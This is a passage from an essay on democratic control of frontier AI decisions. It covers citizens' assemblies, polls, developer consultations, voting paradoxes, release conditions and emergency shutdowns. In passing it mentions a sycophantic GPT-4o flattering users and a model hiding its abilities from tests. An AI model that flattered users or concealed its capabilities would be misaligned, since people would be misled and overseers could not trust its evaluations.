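Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving the public a decision is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of a democratic process. This is narrower than the common view that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, which, taken literally, would give restaurants a say in a new competitor's menu. All three conditions hold for a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack, but not for a customer who dislikes the price of a chatbot.

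A libertarian would say that people should make their own choices about AI, and Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions. They make exceptions for choices that affect others and for cases where people's immediate choices differ from what they would want on reflection. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o fits the second exception, since many users who liked its flattery might have rejected it if asked beforehand. Switching to another product can also be hard once a company has built an AI system into people's devices.

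Another argument is that power over other people can be objectionable even when its holder uses it well. Anthropic may have been right to keep Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, but hospitals depended on its managers choosing to do so and could not insist on it. Some political philosophers call this dependence domination, and value democracy partly for preventing it. The argument applies to officials too, so moving a decision from an unchecked company to an unchecked official would not help much. Austin describes how the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several AI companies, joined a new government task force for managing relations with those companies.

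Developers also profit from their own decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's worries are sincere but notes that they have not led him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He argues that Amodei's regulatory proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and worsen the risks. Karpf's charge is too sweeping, since Anthropic has delayed a large training run and OpenAI has given up a launch, both at some cost. But even an honest company's interests can differ from everyone else's.

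Suppose an early release would earn a developer $10 billion and bring its customers another $5 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society expects to lose $5 billion overall. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss from a disaster is only $5 billion. It therefore expects to gain $5 billion overall, so a rational, law-abiding developer would release the model.

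### Can a diverse group judge well?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, thinks ordinary people can also be good at making such decisions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore's earlier work, which Ovadya and colleagues cite, argues that many people can often reach better decisions than a few because they bring different information and ways of thinking.

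A small example shows how this can work. Suppose hospitals will need nine months to repair a flaw. An engineer, who knows how quickly a programmer can write the repair, estimates four months. A nurse, who knows how rarely a ward can switch off its machines, estimates twelve. Their average is eight, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. In general, if we measure errors by squaring them:

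error of the average = average individual error − diversity of the estimates

Here the average individual error is (25 + 9) / 2 = 17, the diversity is (16 + 16) / 2 = 16, and the error of the average is 1. If the nurse had copied the engineer, the diversity would be zero and the error would be 25.

Votes can work in a similar way. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. This follows from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A large group that has heard misleading evidence can therefore do much worse than a single member. And if a developer supplies all the evidence, the members' mistakes won't be independent.

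These results apply to questions with a correct answer, such as how long repairs will take. They can't settle how much extra risk a patient should bear so that a chemist can have a better research tool. The case for letting the public decide that kind of question rests on people's equal claim to be heard, and experts have no special authority to overrule them.

### The case against

The most common objection is that the public lacks expertise. Few people can judge, for example, whether a test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. But part of a decision often doesn't require expertise. Bachmann and colleagues say that the details of a model's architecture are usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but that people may still have preferences about the properties those details affect, such as whether anyone can explain the model's decisions. They suggest that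 regulators or civil society groups with technical staff could represent the public on such questions.

Facts and values are not always easy to separate. A technical team that chooses what to optimise may also be choosing between accuracy, fairness and cost, and an expert who calls a model "safe enough" has judged how much risk is acceptable. The public therefore needs experts who will explain which of their claims are findings and which are preferences. Experts who work for the developer have reasons not to be clear about this.

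Democratic procedures are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that within four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI developers. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if people invest in better ones, though this is more a hope than a finding. A better reply is that many decisions, like a city's fire code, can be made before they become urgent.

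Some information has to stay secret. In spring 2026, Anthropic knew of thousands of serious, unpatched software flaws. Describing them to an open assembly would have shown attackers where to look. A small panel could hear such evidence in private, or an independent evaluator could summarise it, but everyone else would have to trust the panel or the evaluator. Developers also have an incentive to call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing or valuable to competitors, so somebody outside the company has to be able to check.

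Majorities can harm minorities. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a vote shows what most people prefer, which may differ from the public interest. Everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, for example, but most people may overlook a threat that affects only a small group.

One proposed remedy is quadratic voting, in which people receive a budget of credits and spend the square of the number of votes they cast on an issue. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to delay a model until its safeguards work in a minority language. The ten people who speak the language spend 100 credits each and cast ten votes each. The other 90 don't want to wait but don't care much, so they spend one credit each, and the minority wins by 100 votes to 90. But if the other 90 care slightly more and spend four credits each, they get two votes each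 and win by 180 to 100. As Cohen and Suzor note, the method doesn't restrain a majority that feels strongly. To be protected from such a majority, minorities need rights that no vote can remove and courts that will enforce them.

The last difficulty is deciding who the public is. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and several of the leading developers. When its elected government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided for billions of people who could not vote in US elections. Landemore's global assembly would address this, but the people with the best claim to decide often lack the power to enforce a decision. If the assembly mirrored the world's population, about 40 of every 1,000 members would be American, and the US government would have little reason to obey it.

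Some critics accept all the arguments for democracy and conclude that elected governments should simply regulate. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies can act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders, so companies need democratic processes too. They add that governments may themselves be undemocratic. These points explain why a company's panel might be useful, but not why it should replace a parliament. Nobody outside the company can remove the managers who choose its panel the way voters can remove a legislator who ignores them.

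### Sorting the decisions

Each of these objections applies more to some decisions than to others. We can sort decisions by how much they depend on values and how much they need expertise, speed and secrecy. The ratings below are rough judgements, and particular cases will differ.

| Decision | Values | Expertise | Urgency | Secrecy | Suitable public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | High | Medium | Low | Low | Decide directly, with expert advice |
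| How a model should treat contested political topics | High | Low | Low | Low | Decide directly |
| Who gets early access | Medium | High | Medium | High | Set the criteria |
| Whether to release one model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Set the conditions and settle hard cases |
| Whether a safety test works | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Choose who checks, and hear about disputes |
| Whether to shut a model down in an emergency | Medium | High | High | High | Authorise in advance and review afterwards |

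The more a decision depends on values, the stronger the case for public control. The factors in the other three columns mostly affect when the public should act and through whom. If a decision is urgent, the public can set the rules beforehand. If it depends on secrets, the public can choose someone trustworthy to see them. The public needs to stay out entirely only when a decision is technical and has little effect on anyone outside the company, such as which programming language to use.

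### How much power to hand over

Ovadya and colleagues' *Democratic AI is Possible* sets out six levels that show how a company can gradually hand over a decision to the public. It bases this scale on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in stages. At each step above level 0, the public takes on one more role. The table applies the scale to a developer whose new model can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

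| Level | Role that passes to the public | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer chooses the release date |
| 1 | Informing | A panel recommends a delay, and the developer does as it likes |
| 2 | Specifying | The panel writes a rule, such as 90 days of access for defenders first, which applies unless the developer uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binding | The 90-day rule applies even if the developer objects, provided it is lawful and technically feasible |
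| 4 | Initiating | A binding panel meets automatically whenever tests find such an ability |
| 5 | Governing the process | Public bodies can also change when panels meet and how they work |

A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues place the binding rulings that Meta's Oversight Board makes on individual disputed posts at level 4. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, and the board's broader policy advice is only at level 1. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative, but like the board's policy advice, they only inform the company.

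Ovadya and colleagues rate the quality of a process separately from its level. They ask whether its members are representative, well informed and able to deliberate, whether the organisation can bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. A developer can limit the damage from a poor process by making its decisions binding only for a fixed time, such as two years, or until a model passes some benchmark.

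### Acceptable risk

The level of risk society should accept is the best candidate for a binding public decision. It depends heavily on values, and people can discuss it without knowing dangerous details. It also changes slowly enough for a panel or legislature to spend months on it.

Suppose independent experts estimate that releasing a model creates between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is then between $100 million and $1 billion. If the benefits are worth $400 million, release looks worthwhile at the low estimate and harmful at the high one. More expertise might narrow the range, but until it does, somebody has to choose which estimate to act on, and that is a decision about the burden of proof. A developer might say that critics must show the danger is real, while a hospital might want the developer to show that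 it isn't.

People may also object to simply weighing total benefits against total harms. The benefits could go mostly to software companies and the harms mostly to patients, and many people would consider that trade unfair without compensation. A panel could therefore decide how much risk to allow, who has to prove what, and who must pay if things go wrong. Experts would supply the estimates and explain how uncertain they are.

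A panel might respond by demanding zero risk, which no developer could achieve. The level 3 exception for infeasible rules covers this case, but if the developer judges what is feasible, it could veto a rule by calling it infeasible. It would be safer for an independent engineer or a court to decide.

### One model's release

A decision about a particular model depends on both values and technical findings, and often must be made quickly. The decision about Fable 5, for example, involved a technical question about how well the safeguards worked and a value judgment about how many harmless requests to block. People who write security software and people who fear cyberattacks might reasonably disagree about how many to block.

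Public panels would struggle to keep up if every release needed a new one. A twelve-week panel that began when Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card would have delayed Fable's launch by three weeks. That might be acceptable for a major advance, but developers also make many small updates, few of which justify a twelve-week review.

It makes more sense for the public to set conditions for a whole class of models. Independent testers would report whether each model met them. Models that clearly passed could go ahead, and a standing panel would consider the doubtful ones. The testers could withhold details of unrepaired flaws from the panel, as long as they told it how many remained and how serious they were. Because models' abilities change quickly, the conditions should expire unless renewed.

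Level 2, where the developer keeps a veto, seems a sensible start for release decisions, since a panel's first attempt at conditions may contain technical mistakes. But a developer is most likely to use its veto when the most money is at stake. It should at least have to publish its reasons and identify the condition it thinks is mistaken, so that outsiders can judge whether it is correcting a mistake or evading the condition.

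### An emergency shutdown

Some decisions should not wait for a citizens' assembly, such as how to respond when a model is helping people attack hospitals. Ovadya and colleagues treat the need for an emergency response as a reason to choose a lower level of public power, but they add that a process agreed in advance can handle recurring kinds of emergency.

The public would make its main decisions earlier, through its representatives, who would decide who may order a shutdown, what evidence that person needs and how long the order lasts. It makes sense to require little evidence for a short shutdown and much more for a long one. A mistaken two-day shutdown would only inconvenience most users, while two days of successful attacks may do irreversible damage. The case for requiring more evidence grows as the shutdown continues, especially if hospitals and other services have come to rely on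 the model.

Suppose an order lapsed after 14 days unless an independent panel with access to the secret evidence voted to extend it. In the Fable case, which began on 12 June 2026, the US government would have had to convince the panel by 26 June to extend the order. Fable's general users actually waited until 1 July. Anthropic, which complained that the order lacked specifics, would at least have known that someone outside the government was examining the evidence.

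Review matters because emergency powers are easy to abuse. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public must be able to contest decisions as well as take part in making them. They say this requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information that doesn't come only from the decision-maker. An affected hospital in another country should be able to submit evidence to the review, even though people there couldn't vote for the government that gave the order.

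### Who sets the question

Even a binding vote gives the public less power than it seems to if someone else chooses the question. At level 1, the developer decides when to consult and what to ask. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with people who work on AI, which suggest that commercial labs tend to seek quick advice on narrow matters rather than involve the public in defining the problem. For example, a company might ask the public how a model should word its refusals, but not whether to release it.

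The agenda can affect the outcome even when everyone votes honestly and the organisers count every vote correctly. Suppose three groups of equal size are deciding whether to release a new model to everyone (R), give selected users limited access (L), or hold it back (H).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | R | L | H |
| Cautious reformers | L | H | R |
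| Opponents of privilege | H | R | L |

The third group would prefer that nobody had the model. If anybody is going to have it, they want everyone to have it, because they think limited access gives a few favoured companies an unfair advantage. All three rankings are sensible.

When the options are compared in pairs, release beats limited access by two groups to one, because the keen users and the opponents of privilege prefer it. Limited access beats holding back by the same margin, and so does holding back against release. Whatever the public chooses, two-thirds of voters would prefer another option. Condorcet also discovered this problem, now called a Condorcet cycle.

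If the chair holds one vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against H | L | L against R | Release |
| H against R | H | H against L | Limited access |
| R against L | R | R against H | Hold back |

The option introduced last always wins. A chair who wants the model released can therefore get that result by holding the release option until the second vote, without misleading anyone or changing anyone's opinion.

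A developer can get the same result by leaving out an option. If it asks only whether to release the model now or start with limited access, release wins by two to one. The developer can then truthfully announce that two-thirds of the public chose release, even though two-thirds would have preferred to hold the model back.

Another voting method won't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. Every option gets three points, so the vote is tied. The organiser then adds a fourth option (W), which is to release the model after a pointless week's wait. Every group ranks W just below immediate release. A first choice now earns three points, a second two and a third one.

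| Option | Keen users | Cautious reformers | Opponents of privilege | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| H | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| L | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the fourth option makes release win, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three and nobody prefers the new option to release. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are unavoidable in general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while following any unanimous preference, ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and giving no single person control of the result.

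Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that every vote is arbitrary. If all rankings were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. There would be no cycle if everyone placed the options on a line from open to closed, with limited access in the middle, and preferred options closer to their favourite. The opponents of privilege break this pattern because they rank limited access last. A developer can't assume that no voters think this way, since early access does favour the organisations that get it.

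The cycle can also occur when the groups are unequal. If they make up 45%, 35% and 20% of voters, any two of them still form a majority and the results are the same. Only a group with at least half the votes would end the cycle, so the weight given to each group also matters. Bachmann and colleagues expect that some decisions will call for giving certain groups of stakeholders more influence than others. They want the weights themselves to be set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice, though someone would then have to choose the council.

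An organiser can make manipulation harder. Participants should be able to add options, including not building or releasing the model at all. The organiser should compare every pair of options and publish all the results, so that any cycle is visible. A rule for what happens if a cycle appears should be fixed before anyone knows the rankings. Any rule will favour someone, since a cycle benefits those who want delay if the default is to hold the model back, and the developer if the default is release. For a model whose release nobody can undo, holding back for a limited time is the safer default, because the public can still vote to release it later.

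## Asking the public: polls, consultations and citizens' assemblies

Anyone who wants to know what the public thinks about frontier AI has to choose between hearing from many people briefly and hearing from fewer people at length. A pollster can put set questions to 2,000 people, who answer in a few minutes without preparing. In a public consultation, a developer can ask people to comment on a policy or help to draft it. A citizens' assembly takes much longer, because its members hear evidence and debate before they vote. In 2026, 29 people each spent about 40 hours on an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington.

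### Five polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national US polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
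| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
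| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The biggest gap is between CBS and Quinnipiac, which polled people about a week apart. Both offered four choices, from stopping to speeding up, but Quinnipiac said the purpose of stopping or slowing down was to evaluate the systems' safety. Combined support for those two choices was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, and support for stopping was 30%, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. The margin of error on the difference in combined support is about four points, so chance can't explain the gap.

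The two results may be consistent. A person who is happy with today's pace as long as companies test their systems could tell CBS to keep the current pace and tell Quinnipiac to slow down until the testing is done. The pollsters also recruit people differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap. One pollster could test the effect of wording more cleanly by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

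Smaller differences in wording matter too. Fox named the middle option in its question, and 33% of respondents chose it. The Economist's question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", and 21% said the pace was about right. The gap may come from the wording, or people may have become more worried between January and October. Because the questions differ, the two polls can't measure a trend.

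The same problem affects claims about party. Most Republicans said AI was moving too fast in the Fox (54%), AP-NORC (54%) and Economist (59%) polls. But when CBS asked what companies should do, only 41% of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop. Some people evidently think AI is moving too fast but don't want companies to slow down, or don't trust whoever would force them to.

Support for caution varies with the question. Austin cites 57% support for immediate federal regulation, 63% for a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards, and 86% for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The 63% figure covers two policies at once, and someone might want to stop a local data centre without caring much about the next model. An advocate could truthfully report that 55%, 63%, 77% or 86% of Americans want more caution, depending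 on their purpose.

### What a poll can't choose

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls differ, but if their four choices are ordered from stopping to speeding up, the median respondent in both wants to slow down. If people also prefer choices closer to their own, slowing down would beat stopping in a head-to-head vote by about 87 to 12 based on the CBS poll and 66 to 30 based on the Quinnipiac poll. It would also beat the current pace, by 55 to 44 and 77 to 19 respectively.

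But "slow down" could mean very different policies. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a slowdown, and so is a cap on research computing that might delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A legislator can't learn from the polls which kind of slowdown people want, who should enforce it, or what should happen if a rival doesn't slow down. Similarly, Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls about regulation in general give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals.

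A pollster could ask about each proposal separately, but would have to explain it first. Few people know how a limit on internal use differs from a limit on release, and the person who writes the explanation can influence the answer. People still answer when they are given no explanation. In the three polls for which Hendrix lists "don't know", only 1% to 7% of people chose it. Many of the others were probably giving an impression. Such answers are good evidence that voters are uneasy, but not of which remedy they would accept.

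Polls about the pace of AI also don't show how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. A politician who saw both results might conclude that ignoring the majority would lose them few votes.

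### Consultations run with developers

Developers have run several consultations since 2022. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, so organisers can look for statements with support across groups. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each.

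Anthropic's researchers then removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest in the form their training method needed. About half the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible. The researchers trained one small model on each version. The two models did about equally well at language and maths, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test.

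In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison, and the improvement may have come from a few sentences about objectivity that Anthropic's staff could have written themselves.

The effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution, published in January 2026, after consulting the model and a few outside experts, and that Claude's tens of millions of users had no part in it. In 2025 Anthropic did use an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped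 to use it for. But they were all Claude users, so people who avoid AI or can't afford it had no chance to take part.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded methods for collecting public views on how AI should behave. OpenAI picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype. It later set up a team to continue the work, but the prototypes didn't set any rules for its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

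The follow-up, which OpenAI called collective alignment, did lead to changes in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec. It reported in August 2025 that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages, postponed other changes and rejected a few. Outsiders can check the accepted changes by comparing versions of the document, which makes this the easiest of the consultations to judge. But OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decision on every disagreement.

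Meta's Community Forums involved more discussion. In 2022 Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to talk in small online groups about harassment in virtual reality. Two more forums followed in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants, on how chatbots should handle issues such as cultural differences and stored data. The forums showed that people in many countries can deliberate at the same time, but it's harder to find a specific model or policy that Meta changed as a result.

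| Consultation | Participants | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A research model, and one principle in the constitution of a deployed model |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Prototypes and a new team at OpenAI |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |
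| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people, then over 1,000 in each of two forums | Advice to Meta |

These consultations were all about how AI products should behave. None of them asked people whether or when a developer should release a model, so they couldn't have changed a release.

### A public council for AI constitutions

Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the people who live with its consequences. Anthropic could do this repeatedly through a standing public council, with members chosen by lottery and replaced every year or so. The council could write only the passages that depend most on values, such as how Claude should discuss abortion or when it should refuse a request that is legal but risky. Anthropic would have to accept the council's wording or publish a reason for rejecting it, which would be level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues'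 scale.

Someone would also have to check that the wording changed how the model behaved. A developer can adopt a principle and then train a model that doesn't follow it well, so the council would need test results for each passage as well as the final text. It would also have to decide whose values counted. A single council for users in 159 countries might produce something bland, while regional councils could write different rules about the same subject. Regional rules would also encourage authoritarian governments to demand their own.

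Landemore proposes a much larger plan, a global constitution written in three stages. In the first, AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. If AI advances too fast for the later stages, the world would at least have the draft.

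The draft would have the obvious weakness of leaving most people out. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that is only about one person in eight. Landemore accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. The people excluded often waited a very long time, though, so a lot depends on whether the second and third stages happen.

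The models that summarise people's answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, although a few companies would still control them all. Organisers could also have people summarise a random sample of the answers by hand and compare their summaries with the models'.

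### How an assembly works: Snohomish County

Citizens' assemblies are common outside the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies on subjects from drug policy to abortion by November 2021, according to DemNext's *AI governance*. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024. Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people, became the largest US jurisdiction to hold an assembly when it asked residents how the county government should use AI.

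The idea for the assembly came partly from reporters who had found local officials in Washington state using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The nonprofit Civic Genius ran the assembly over three weekends in the spring of 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes it in detail.

**Selection.** Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to people on voter and tax lists and delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then chose 40 respondents who together resembled the county in age, gender, race and geography. According to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. This explains why New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* lists 40 participants while other accounts list 29.

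Organisers choose among the volunteers this way because volunteers aren't typical. Suppose people over 65 make up 15% of a county but 40% of those who reply. A simple lottery would give them about 16 of 40 seats, while a lottery with quotas would give them six. But quotas only correct for what the organisers measure. One Snohomish member joined because she was "very against AI", and another was a software engineer who used it every day. If one type had been much keener to reply than the other, the assembly could have matched the county's ages and races and still been unusually hostile or friendly to AI. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking volunteers about AI on the reply form and setting quotas based on their answers.

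A small assembly can also leave out a minority group by chance. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random group of 29 people has about a 23% chance of including none of its members.

Members heard from university experts in law and computing, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. Some were surprised that the county had adopted so many before asking them. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members thought they should have heard from the people whose work they were writing rules for. They had a point, because the assembly could have learned what county staff do and still remained independent.

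Facilitators alternated between pairs, small tables and whole-group discussion so that members who disliked speaking in public could still contribute. In one exercise, members acted out a call to an automated emergency line that failed to recognise a heart attack. They later posted draft proposals on the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was a more sensible limit.

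Members voted anonymously and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Each needed 80% support to pass, so if all 29 members voted, any six could block one. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 voted, that was 23 votes, one fewer than it needed.

The assembly's one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem, after considering the problem's scale and the tool's accuracy and accountability. Other recommendations would require staff to check by hand any automated outcome that harms a resident, and to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI. The assembly also wanted a board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's AI.

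The high threshold gave the council a list that almost everyone in the room could accept. It also filtered out some of the hardest questions, like the one about jobs, where a council most needs to know what compromises people would accept, though the final report separately listed proposals with more than 50% support. An 80% rule for deciding whether to release a model would mostly help whichever side benefits when no decision is reached.

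The county council had promised beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. The council can still accept all, some or none of the recommendations. By the definitions used for the developers' consultations, the assembly was also a consultation, though a much more thorough one than theirs.

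Some members said the discussions had changed their views, though these are only individual reports. The software engineer paid more attention to social effects by the end, and a member who had hoped to stop everything came to see the value of AI translation. The organisers asked an outside group, FIDE North America, to evaluate the process, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* states that the same group would also advise on the design. It would be better to have an evaluator who had no part in the design.

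Snohomish shows that ordinary people with very different opinions of AI can agree on detailed rules for using it. It is weaker evidence about frontier decisions, because the members were writing rules for their own county's offices. They didn't need secret information, no company stood to lose billions, and no foreign rival could gain from their caution. In September, KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) covered a 40-person assembly in Utah that was somewhat closer to frontier decisions because it dealt with AI policy more broadly.

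### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has promoted assemblies on AI since at least 2023 (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*). The most ambitious version is the global assembly on the pace of frontier AI that she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed in September 2026. Such an assembly would need a way to choose its members, someone to convene it and a reason for anyone to obey it.

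Landemore and Tang's assembly would match the makeup of the world's population, so if it had 100 members, about 18 would be Indian and 17 Chinese. Many members would never have used a frontier model. The technology can still affect them, for example through a cyberattack or a lost job, so their inexperience isn't a reason to exclude them, but they would need more preparation and good interpreters.

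The assembly's independence from developers and governments would be harder to guarantee. Members go home afterwards, where a government could pressure anyone who had voted against its policy. Secret ballots would help, but they wouldn't stop a government from controlling which of its citizens could take part.

In her plan for a global constitution, Landemore names the United Nations as the natural convener of the concluding assembly, and as a guarantee that the companies that start the process don't end up owning it. The UN has the standing to invite people from almost every country. But it is an organisation of governments, and the United States and China are two of its most powerful members, so its involvement could weaken the independence that Landemore and Tang want for an assembly on the pace of AI. A charity would be more independent of governments but would struggle to get the most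 important ones to listen.

Reema Patel and Rich Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up, at first to deal with climate change. Efforts to consult the public on AI may be able to build on it.

Landemore and Tang argue that American and Chinese developers would slow down without being forced to if each could be confident that the others were doing the same, as in game theory's "stag hunt". That would take a way to verify what developers do and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, but Landemore and Tang think the assembly would be a more credible witness, because evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

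This answer is clever because it gives governments a selfish reason to want the assembly, but it works only if they believe it. Beijing might see an assembly full of Western-trained facilitators as a Western project, and Washington might see 17 Chinese members as a security risk. The assembly would also depend completely on the evaluators, since a hundred people chosen by lottery can't tell for themselves whether a data centre is running a forbidden training job.

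Landemore gives a different reason for obeying the global constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which has gained influence over decades. Those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips. But the governments and companies that control the chips and research are largely the ones the constitution would restrain, so they would have to punish each other or themselves. A statement of what AI is for might reasonably gain authority over decades, but that is too slow for decisions about pace, such as whether to delay next spring's models. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the main treaties that turned it into binding law took effect in 1976.

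National citizens' assemblies can lead to changes in the law more directly than global ones. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change. A global assembly's proposals can't be put to a binding vote in this way because there is no worldwide electorate.

In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz would focus on counties and regions instead. A county or region can act on what its assembly decides, as Snohomish can, but it can't control a model that a company trains elsewhere. A compromise is to connect public deliberation to existing international bodies. One of five options in Connected by Data's *The role of citizens in AI governance* (2024) is for regional panels to comment on scientific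 reports and send delegates to global summits. These panels would have much less power than the assembly Landemore and Tang want, but they could begin without anyone agreeing to obey them.

### Cost, speed and capture

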